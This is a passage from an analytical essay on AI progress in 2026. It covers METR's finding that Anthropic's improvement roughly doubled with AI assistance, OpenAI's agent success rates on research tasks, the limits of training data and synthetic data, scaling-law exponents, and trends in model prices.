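METR listed reasons why these figures could be too high. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal rate look fast. The figures could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

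Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration on public measures came from catching up with its rivals. Catching up did help, but in February 2026 Anthropic was only about 2 points behind the public trend line. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate of 13.6 points a year adds about 12 extra points over a year. Even if points on the two indexes are only roughly equivalent, most of the gain must have another cause.

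### Why the unreleased models matter

Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up rose through the autumn, from at least 1.5 in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in its report on Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR added scores from models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express gives their code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

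Without these models, a single jump explains the data fairly well. Suppose Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 points was the only change, and Anthropic then continued at its old rate. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from October 2025 to October 2026 would still be about 1.5 times as steep as the old line, because the fit would spread the mid-period jump over the whole year. A measured speed-up of 1.7 times is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change.

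Extending the old trend line and Mythos Preview's score to October 2026 shows how far apart the two explanations should be by then:

| Explanation | Expected score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|
| Old trend, no change | 160 |
| One jump at Mythos Preview, then the old rate | 166 |
| 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025 | 172 |

The single-jump and faster-trend lines are 6 points apart, slightly more than the usual error in one score. Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5 in July both scored close to the single-jump line. Mowshowitz argues that METR's chart no longer fits that line once it includes the unreleased models.

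He is probably right, but the estimate of 1.9 isn't enough to prove it, because its interval starts at 1.5, about what a single jump would produce. The case therefore depends on several late models scoring above the single-jump line. The models' dates also matter, as they do in OpenAI's chart of training losses. If a chart dates public models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of training, recent progress looks faster than it was. A two-month difference would account for about 2 points at the old rate, or a third of the gap.

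### How much of it came from AI

METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before, other causes alone would have made it about 1.2 times as fast:

1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

The estimate is for October 2026. METR thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share had grown since.

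AI contributed mostly by helping human researchers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important stages of training.

The most dramatic evidence, from informal Slack polls, is also the weakest. Anthropic employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight because people put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had criticised a similar staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

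In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly fortyfold gain in individual productivity. Even a true twelvefold gain would fall well short of that. Either the estimate was too pessimistic or something besides individual productivity contributed.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and was much more confident about this than about what did cause it. This counts against Todd's early suggestion that an unusually large increase in training compute was behind Mythos Preview. A larger model may still have helped, but as part of the usual growth in compute.

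Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute as an explanation, because a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and AI agents. Spending on agents is both an input and a way of using AI in research, so METR and the economists may partly be describing the same thing.

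### One break at each company

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025 each went through one similar break in trend. Both breaks may have come from the move to large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic made later. On this reading, the faster trend is real, but it began with a change of method that a company can make only once, so it would not keep accelerating as AI took over more of the research.

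The two breaks are about the same size. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier, which OpenAI mostly led at the time, sped up by about 90% in 2024, and Anthropic's factor of 1.9 is the same increase. METR's view that other causes were important in late 2025 also fits. Its finding on compute fits too, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making the total grow any faster.

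Anthropic's release dates are harder to explain on nostalgebraist's reading. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could already reason at length, in February 2025, about eight months before the break, so the reading holds only if Anthropic didn't greatly expand this training until later. The reading can explain why progress became faster in 2025, but METR judges that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up by October 2026. If METR is right, AI has since become a larger cause.

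If AI assistance can double a company's rate of progress, OpenAI should have sped up too, because its researchers use AI agents heavily. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch's index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 for the frontier since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, which is what nostalgebraist's reading predicts for a company that had already gone through its break. However, OpenAI's use of agents grew most after May 2026, so much of its effect may not yet appear in a slope that starts in August 2025.

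Results from future models should make it easier to tell the explanations apart. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of all compute. If reinforcement learning caused the break in Anthropic's trend, the company's pace should level off or fall in the same way. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve. Another year at about 1.9 times the old rate would rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview but would not show what caused the faster pace.

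Anthropic could provide a more direct test by publishing how much compute its newest methods need to match an older model, measured at regular intervals. A sudden improvement in late 2025 followed by steady progress would support nostalgebraist's view, while efficiency gains that kept accelerating through 2026 would support METR's. McCandlish said in November that the company would publish an analysis of its own progress within weeks.

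Even an accelerating trend might not become self-sustaining. In an earlier essay, from September, Naam estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong for that to happen. METR, however, saw no clear sign that data, compute or a shortage of new methods would stop further progress within twelve months. It wasn't confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the inquiry.

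### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

Benchmarks can rise quickly without a similar gain in everyday work. OpenAI has published the most detailed evidence on this, from the tasks its researchers actually give to coding agents. In the November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), it estimated how often agents finished such tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
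|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success varied greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run and 72% of technical questions. Their success rate was only 35% for launching a run, 29% for building environments for training and testing, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to customers.

This makes the increase hard to interpret. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If a fifth of the work moved from serving code to monitoring, for example, the average success rate would rise by about 11 points without any improvement in the model. Researchers could also give better agents harder work, in which case the figures would understate the gain.

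Naam regards these tasks as a better guide than benchmarks. After allowing for unclear or impossible tasks, he estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. For Google, which published similar data, he gets about 9 minutes. Estimates that convert index scores into METR's time horizon are 33 and 41 times as long. He finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such estimates predict.

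Part of the difference arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to a task. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might finish up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33 times to about three.

Much of the apparent lack of growth comes from using an 80% success rate. METR's formula can convert OpenAI's two success rates for each month into rough time horizons, using about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range of task lengths.

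| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the four months in recent estimates for METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon hardly moved. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable at short ones. The 80% figures are extrapolated a long way from only two data points per curve, but they are close to Naam's estimate.

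Unclear instructions and broken tools also lower the 80% horizon. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, though nobody outside OpenAI can check how many tasks were impossible.

Naam's evidence is therefore strong against claims that today's agents can reliably do a day's research alone, but weaker against METR's main finding, which is about how fast Anthropic improves on well-specified tasks. A company can double that pace while its agents still need constant supervision. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that agents at OpenAI cut the time to test an experimental tool from several days to one, but that seemingly complete work could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

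OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Someone indifferent between 100 colleagues without agents and 60 with them values the agents at about 1.7 times normal productivity, far below the twelvefold gain reported at Anthropic. Differences between the companies may explain some of this gap, but it is a good reason not to use either survey to calculate the speed-up.

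### Where compute still matters

METR's finding does not mean that Anthropic could stop adding compute. Growth in compute at a steady rate can support steady progress without explaining why progress got faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company gains 14 points a year, half from more compute and half from better methods. If AI then triples the contribution from methods, the total doubles:

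- before: 7 + 7 = 14 points a year;
- after: 7 + 21 = 28 points a year.

Compute explains none of the acceleration here, but if Anthropic's compute stopped growing, its progress would immediately slow by a quarter. It would probably slow further later, since researchers need compute to test new methods.

This is also why METR's team had expected no large speed-up. Progress depended on growing compute, and further improvements would probably be harder to find, so a speed-up would require a large increase in some other input. AI agents seem to have become that input, and they run on compute too. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up 62% from September, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. For each researcher, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, 11 times as much as in May. METR ruled out faster growth in the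 compute used for training, but not in the compute used to run AI agents as researchers.

Of the recent cases, this one is the least favourable to the belief that progress comes mainly from larger models, because Anthropic apparently doubled its pace without increasing training compute any faster. It also fits somewhat poorly with Amodei's broader view that clever techniques matter little compared with compute and data, because if AI sped up progress by helping researchers find better methods, those methods mattered a great deal.

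Sutton's essay allows for this more easily. He wanted systems that can discover things for themselves, and an agent that runs experiments uses computation for work that once depended entirely on people. But people have supplied most of the ideas so far. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea was his own but started to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

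## Whether training data is running out

Larger models need more text as well as more computation, but the supply of text is growing far more slowly than the supply of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites figures from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which suggest that web text grows by a roughly constant amount each year. If both trends hold, developers will eventually have enough chips for a model but not enough text to train it.

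The scaling law shows how quickly the need for text grows. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and DeepMind's Chinchilla work recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give:

tokens = √(20 × compute ÷ 6)

Training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the text required doubles every year.

### The stock of public text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), written for Epoch AI, is the best-known forecast. It estimates the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

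In the full paper, Villalobos and colleagues multiply the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the average amount of text on a page. This gives 510 trillion tokens, though it could be as low as 130 trillion or as high as 2,100 trillion. They assume that 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, is good enough for training. They then multiply by up to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once.

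"Will we run out of data?" (Villalobos et al., 2024) projects that a single training run will need the whole stock of public human-written text by 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The date comes sooner if developers train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which many do because smaller models are cheaper to run. At five times the recommended tokens per parameter, a run would need the whole stock by 2027, and at a hundred times, by 2025.

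In 2022, they first forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised this after other researchers found that well-filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models could reuse text with little loss. These findings made the estimated stock at least ten times larger, although people had not written much more text. The current estimate could be wrong by a similar factor.

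It is hard to say how much of the stock developers have used by late 2026, because the leading companies don't disclose their training data. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 gives 2 trillion tokens for that model, and *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives 15.6 trillion for Llama 3. A rough estimate for newer models can start from Greenblatt's guess that Claude Mythos Preview took 10^27 FLOP:

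- at the Chinchilla ratio, the model would need about 58 trillion tokens;
- at five times that ratio, it would need about 130 trillion.

These amounts are a fifth and two-fifths of the effective stock. If the amount needed doubles every year, it will reach 300 trillion tokens between mid-2027 and late 2028, so the forecast still looks reasonable. But the estimate depends on a guess about compute and ignores training other than pretraining.

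Not all of this text is available to developers. Jones (2024), in *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?*, reported a sharp increase in the number of websites that block AI companies' crawlers. Companies are also looking for text that isn't online. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026) describes them buying old books in single orders of 1,000 to a million copies.

Sutskever drew wide attention to the limit in December 2024, when he said at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more" (Low, 2024). He compared the internet's text to oil, although The Decoder pointed out that data, unlike oil, can be copied. He also said existing data could still take AI further. According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he expected agents and synthetic data (data generated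 by models) to come next.

### Training on the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure how useful repeated text is for training. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

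They fitted a formula in which each repetition adds a little less than the one before. If *r* is the number of repetitions after the first pass, then:

effective text = unique text × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−*r*/15))]

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 times the original | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 times | 91% |
| 16 | 10.5 times | 63% |
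| 40 | 14.9 times | 36% |

Under this formula, no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times the original text.

Newer measurements are less encouraging. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) agree that a second pass is nearly as good as fresh text, at 87% to 102% of its value. But at the Chinchilla ratio, they find that the average value of a repeated token falls to half after about five passes, compared with about 25 under the older formula. Part of the difference is that the older formula can't represent harm from repetition. In about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check, the model ended up worse than if it had read the text only once.

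Larger models also tolerated less repetition when the amount of text stayed the same. The best number of passes through the text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. If this holds for frontier models, which are hundreds of times larger, repetition will help least for the models that are shortest of text. Muennighoff and colleagues thought that better safeguards against memorising the text could prevent the harm from repetition. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so adding the gain from repetition to it would count that gain twice.

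A developer can also train a larger model on the same text. The Chinchilla formula separates the avoidable error into two parts:

loss = floor + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β

Both exponents are about 0.3, and the two parts are about equal when a developer divides compute well. An infinitely large model would therefore remove only the first part, or half the avoidable error. Halving both parts would reduce error by the same amount, but would take ten times the parameters and ten times the text (2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10), and so a hundred times the compute. This is why Villalobos and colleagues estimate that making models larger with a fixed stock of text could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levels off.

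Running out of new text would therefore slow pretraining gradually. Size still helps, particularly with knowledge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger Pro model did much better than the smaller Flash on tests of knowledge, and attributes this to the number of parameters.

### Text that models write themselves

Models can produce a lot of text. OpenAI's models alone reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained on another model's output can lose information about the original human text, and the loss gets worse if developers repeat the process.

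Suppose, for example, that one document in a million mentions some rare fact, and each new model learns only from a million documents written by the previous one. Even if each model reproduces the fact at the right rate, there is a 37% chance that none of the million documents contains it. The next model and its successors then never learn it. Over many rounds the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Keeping the original documents in the training data prevents this loss, and Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human and synthetic text reduced the damage.

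The kind of synthetic text also matters. The lecture *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026) describes experiments in which rephrasing existing text caused no deterioration, while newly generated textbook-style text did harm when it made up a large share of the data. This is probably because a rephrased page keeps the information in the original. Rephrasing therefore seems better suited to getting more from human text than to replacing it.

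Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, beat GPT-4o on tests of science and mathematics after training on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, roughly 40% of its training data. This is good evidence that synthetic text can help a small model, but leading models need at least 25 times as much data. Vintage Data's *Synthetic pretraining* reports that developers in 2026 were moving towards trillions of synthetic tokens, and generating them had become a significant part of the compute budget. Where this works, a company can overcome a shortage of text by buying more computation.

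Synthetic data works best for tasks a program can check, as in the training of reasoning models, because the model then learns from more than its own guesses. Legal arguments and business plans are much harder to check. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that purely synthetic data still often does worse than a mixture that includes human work.

### Other media, private text and hired writers

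Training on images and video would delay a data shortage but not prevent it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its videos to 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the 510 trillion tokens of text would roughly quadruple the raw stock. The largest training sets have been growing about 2.4-fold a year, so this would postpone the shortage by less than two years, even if a language model learned as much from images and video as from the equivalent amount of text.

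Other kinds of data could help more. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into a limited amount of English text could double the effective data, even for tasks in ordinary language. Scientific databases, such as those for genetics, are much larger than the web's text, but it isn't clear how much a language model can learn from them.

Social media and messaging apps also hold huge amounts of private text. Using it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would seriously violate users' privacy, and the data is spread across competing companies. Paying people to write enough general text would be extremely expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

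### How much more text models need than people

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel argues that models' need for so much data reveals a deeper weakness. He says AI has improved mainly because developers have added more and better data and used more compute to produce it. He sees little sign that models have become more sample-efficient (able to learn a skill from fewer examples).

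He compares a model with a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 200 million words by the age of 18:

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million

Patel puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If one word counts as one token, 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times what the person takes in, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. Patel's figure of "close to a million fold" is therefore near the top of the range.

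The comparison leaves out what people see and feel. Patel estimates that including it would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have had only 100 times as much data as a person. He argues that this extra information can't explain the difference, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. But a deaf child still sees and touches things, so the example shows only that no single sense is essential.

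Another objection, which Amodei suggested, is that evolution did the human brain's pretraining. Patel answers that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store what a frontier model stores in terabytes. He thinks evolution more probably supplied good rules for learning, which would support his point that people have a better learning method than models. He adds that models need many examples even for skills they learn after pretraining, whereas an educated adult doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

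Larger models learn more from each token, but the Chinchilla formula implies that this gain is limited too. By the same calculation as before, even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth of the text to reach the same loss, so making present models larger would close only a small part of a 50,000-fold gap.

The raw ratio still overstates the difference in efficiency, because a frontier model learns far more than any 18-year-old knows, including dozens of languages and much of medicine and law. A model that learns inefficiently can still be useful. Patel himself points out that a company trains a model once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

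### Better data or better methods?

The researcher Beren Millidge made a similar case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* in August 2025. He thinks better data explains much of the progress that compute can't, which forecasters often credit to better algorithms. For example, the Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes most of this to a larger training set that is much closer to the benchmark tasks. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* similarly credits most of the progress in mathematics to better datasets, and mentions that one Qwen model was trained on up to a trillion tokens of mathematical text.

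Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence. He proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, using the same compute each time. Patel and Han ran such an experiment in September 2026, using public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They reported in their article, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, that most of the improvement came from the data.

This supports Millidge, but the researchers warn against concluding that work on the models mattered little. The experiment was fairly small and covered only pretraining, as OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* shows. A small experiment would miss the better designs that help only in large training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that most progress in AI software may come either from better data or from a few methods that depend on scale.

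As further evidence, Patel notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that competitors can quickly copy data by collecting a model's answers, but can't copy its training methods that way. The short delay fits his view but doesn't prove it, because methods also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs.

### The return of expert systems

Companies increasingly pay for data that doesn't exist on the web. Millidge estimated in 2025 that Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply it, each had revenue of about $1 billion. Their experts write questions, worked answers and marking guides. Other workers build training environments, which can include close copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb where a model practises shopping or booking. Patel found job listings for people to polish Word documents and draft realistic legal filings,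 and says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build example financial models.

Millidge compares this to expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied rules taken from human specialists. These systems worked in narrow fields, but each new field required more rules. Specialists now supply examples instead, and the model imitates them. If the comparison is right, AI companies are building in human knowledge because it brings quick results, which is what Sutton warned against.

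In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that training models to use office software, which he later asked Amodei about, is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AGI isn't close. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training process for each small task, which may be slightly different in the next laboratory.

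Patel accepts that it is cheaper to teach a model to use common tools, such as web browsers, once during training than again in every company. But he thinks most jobs also depend on skills specific to one workplace.

A more basic reply is that the experts' data goes into a general learner. An expert system could apply only the rules it had, whereas a language model can combine an example with everything else it has learned. A training environment that checks only the result also lets the model find a better method than the expert's. Forethought says some human-built environments already produce data better than human work.

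Models can also take over some of the experts' work. Forethought expects them to write demonstrations, tests and training environments. A commenter in *we run out of data in 2028-2031* argues that developers have in some sense already run out of data, and that progress continued because they made more. This reply is still partly unproven, since in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still needed help to build most of the environments they were assigned.

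These replies show that current models aren't expert systems in the old sense, but they don't fully answer the objection. Sutton's argument depends on whether each new skill takes less human work as compute grows. If it does, the experts are helping a general method get started. If every new profession still takes hundreds of specialists, progress depends on hiring as well as compute, and Millidge's comparison is fair. Total spending can't settle the question because it would rise either way as companies taught their models more skills.

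### The limit and the models of 2026

The strong claim that a lack of data would stop progress has failed so far. In 2026 the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at its earlier pace, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply, and METR found no clear sign that data would soon halt progress at Anthropic.

The earlier plateau in OpenAI's loss is also poor evidence of a data shortage. At the Chinchilla ratio, GPT-4 would have needed about 8 trillion tokens, and a model with ten times its compute would need about 27 trillion, which is still less than a tenth of the estimated stock. A shortage of chips and the lower cost of reinforcement learning explain the plateau better.

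A weaker claim that limited data reduces the gains from pretraining may well be right. Forethought thinks a lack of high-quality web text already held progress back in 2025, but that reinforcement learning made up for it. The fall in OpenAI's loss doesn't refute this, because OpenAI measured it on company code. Models can generate and check code unusually easily, so progress there is only weak evidence that developers have enough good text on other subjects.

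Forethought also expects progress to slow, though not stop, once training data is as good as the best human work. Until then, companies can improve their data by filtering the web and hiring better experts. After that, models have to create better examples than any person has written, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer. Forethought adds that the slowdown may be small if fields already near this limit haven't slowed. The mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that models can pass the limit where a computer can verify every step. There is much less evidence that they can do so in fields such as law and management, where it may take years to find out whether a judgement was good.

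## What each further gain costs

Even for a developer with enough good data, the scaling law implies that each further gain requires more compute than the last. Halving the avoidable error takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, where α is the exponent of the scaling law. That is 2^10, or 1,024 times as much, for an exponent of 0.1, and 2^20, or about a million times as much, for an exponent of 0.05.

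### Are such small exponents sustainable?

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, put the exponents of language models between 0.05 and 0.10 and call growth with such small exponents unsustainable. They compare training with a computer simulation that divides space into a grid. Halving the error takes 1.4 times as many points with a typical grid method and four times as many samples with random sampling, which specialists already consider slow.

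They also give a reason for the small exponents. Suppose the data vary in *d* independent directions, and a model divides that space into cells and approximates the answer in each. Halving the width of every cell takes 2^*d* times as many cells, so progress is very slow when *d* is large. A simple version of this theory gives an exponent of about 4/*d*. Succi and colleagues put *d* at around 100 for modern chatbots, which would make the exponent 0.04.

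The exponent depends on how researchers fit the curve. Leaving out a floor for unavoidable loss makes the exponent look smaller. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, subtracted a floor and measured an exponent of 0.093 in small models. They cite 0.154 from DeepMind's Chinchilla work, which used different data and a different tokenizer. The last column assumes training compute keeps growing fourfold a year and methods stay the same.

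| Exponent | Compute needed to halve the avoidable error | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1,000,000× | 10 years |
| 0.093 | about 1,700× | 5.4 years |
| 0.10 | 1,024× | 5 years |
| 0.154 | about 90× | 3.2 years |

Succi and colleagues reply that a floor doesn't help, because the total loss falls ever more slowly as it approaches the floor. This is true, but the total loss is a poor measure of what a developer gains. If the floor on OpenAI's test data were 0.50, a model with a loss of 0.76 would have 0.26 of avoidable error. Halving that error would lower the total loss to 0.63, a fall of only 17%. Whether the improvement is worth a thousand times the compute depends on what people can do with the better model.

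### Small errors in long tasks

The best-known argument that further gains could be worth the cost concerns long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a formula. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes *t* steps with probability *p^t*.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length at which the chance is one half |
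|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score on a short test, but lets it complete tasks ten times as long. A short benchmark can therefore make it look as if progress has nearly stopped while the model is becoming much more useful.

This shows that a small gain in accuracy can be valuable, but it can still take a lot of compute. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy cuts the error rate tenfold. If errors per step fell in proportion to the avoidable loss, and that loss scaled as compute to the power of −0.1, this improvement would take ten billion times the compute. A year's fourfold growth in compute would then lengthen the tasks a model can complete by only about 15%, whereas METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, or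 grown eightfold a year. Either errors on the important steps fall much faster than the average loss, or most of the growth comes from something other than larger pretraining runs.

Sinha and colleagues' experiments suggest that both size and reasoning matter. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns the accuracy of even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had fallen below 50%. Within each family, larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink, though each family had at most four sizes.

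Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, contrary to the formula's assumption. To find out why, the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Making models larger did not fix this, but training them to reason did. When models had to add many numbers in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 432.

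Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where a model can often notice and correct a mistake. Self-correction breaks the formula's other assumption, that mistakes go uncorrected, and could let a model complete longer tasks even if no single step became more reliable.

### The price of an old ability and the price of a record

Some of the prices customers pay for models' answers have risen while others have fallen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. The token counts matter because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. The paper then estimated how quickly the price of a given score fell, using models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

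| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

After allowing for cheaper hardware and weaker competition among closed models, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in prices to better methods. That estimate rests on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. Prices fell fastest for high scores. On GPQA, they fell 31-fold a year in the top group and 1.7-fold in the bottom group.

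Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can be true because new records keep coming from models that use more computation. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The rise is less certain than the fall, since only five to seven models set records on each benchmark.

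Higher spending also accounts for part of the apparent progress. GPQA scores improved only about half as fast when cost was held constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and software, possibly because reinforcement learning improved those skills without making each answer more expensive.

More recent estimates disagree about how quickly prices are falling. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price was falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per token at constant quality fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Almost all of the fall came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price, since existing models seldom got cheaper. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025. Zhu found no fall between January and July 2026,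 although the interval is wide enough to allow a modest one.

Much of the difference comes from what the studies measure. Epoch tracks the lowest price for each level of performance, across models and reasoning settings, whereas Zhu's index covers everything for sale. A customer who switches to the best deal every few months saves far more than one who stays with the same supplier. Even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell by only about 37% to 57% a year, depending on the ability required. But those ability levels were already common in January 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell slowly for older abilities.

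The price per completed task would be the most useful figure, but it is the least certain. Zhu withdrew an earlier estimate of it in November because every interval included both a rise and a fall. The data measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so they could not show whether models had come to use fewer tokens. They also covered too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's estimate.

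Redwood Research argues that bills are rising mostly because tasks are getting longer. Epoch AI similarly notes that harder tasks often need more steps. Redwood estimates that a frontier model costs roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks at its 50% time horizon, and that this share has not risen. That figure somewhat understates the cost of using models, because half of the attempts at that horizon fail. The cost per success is about 6% of a person's, and someone still has to find out which attempts failed. But even at several times that cost, the model would be cheaper than a person, so the cost of using frontier models is not yet a strong reason to expect progress to stop.

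### How long a lead lasts

Since old abilities get cheaper while new ones get more expensive, a top-tier model is worth its price only until cheaper models catch up. In 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.2 Sol each matched their company's earlier top-tier model within four months, at half the cost or less.

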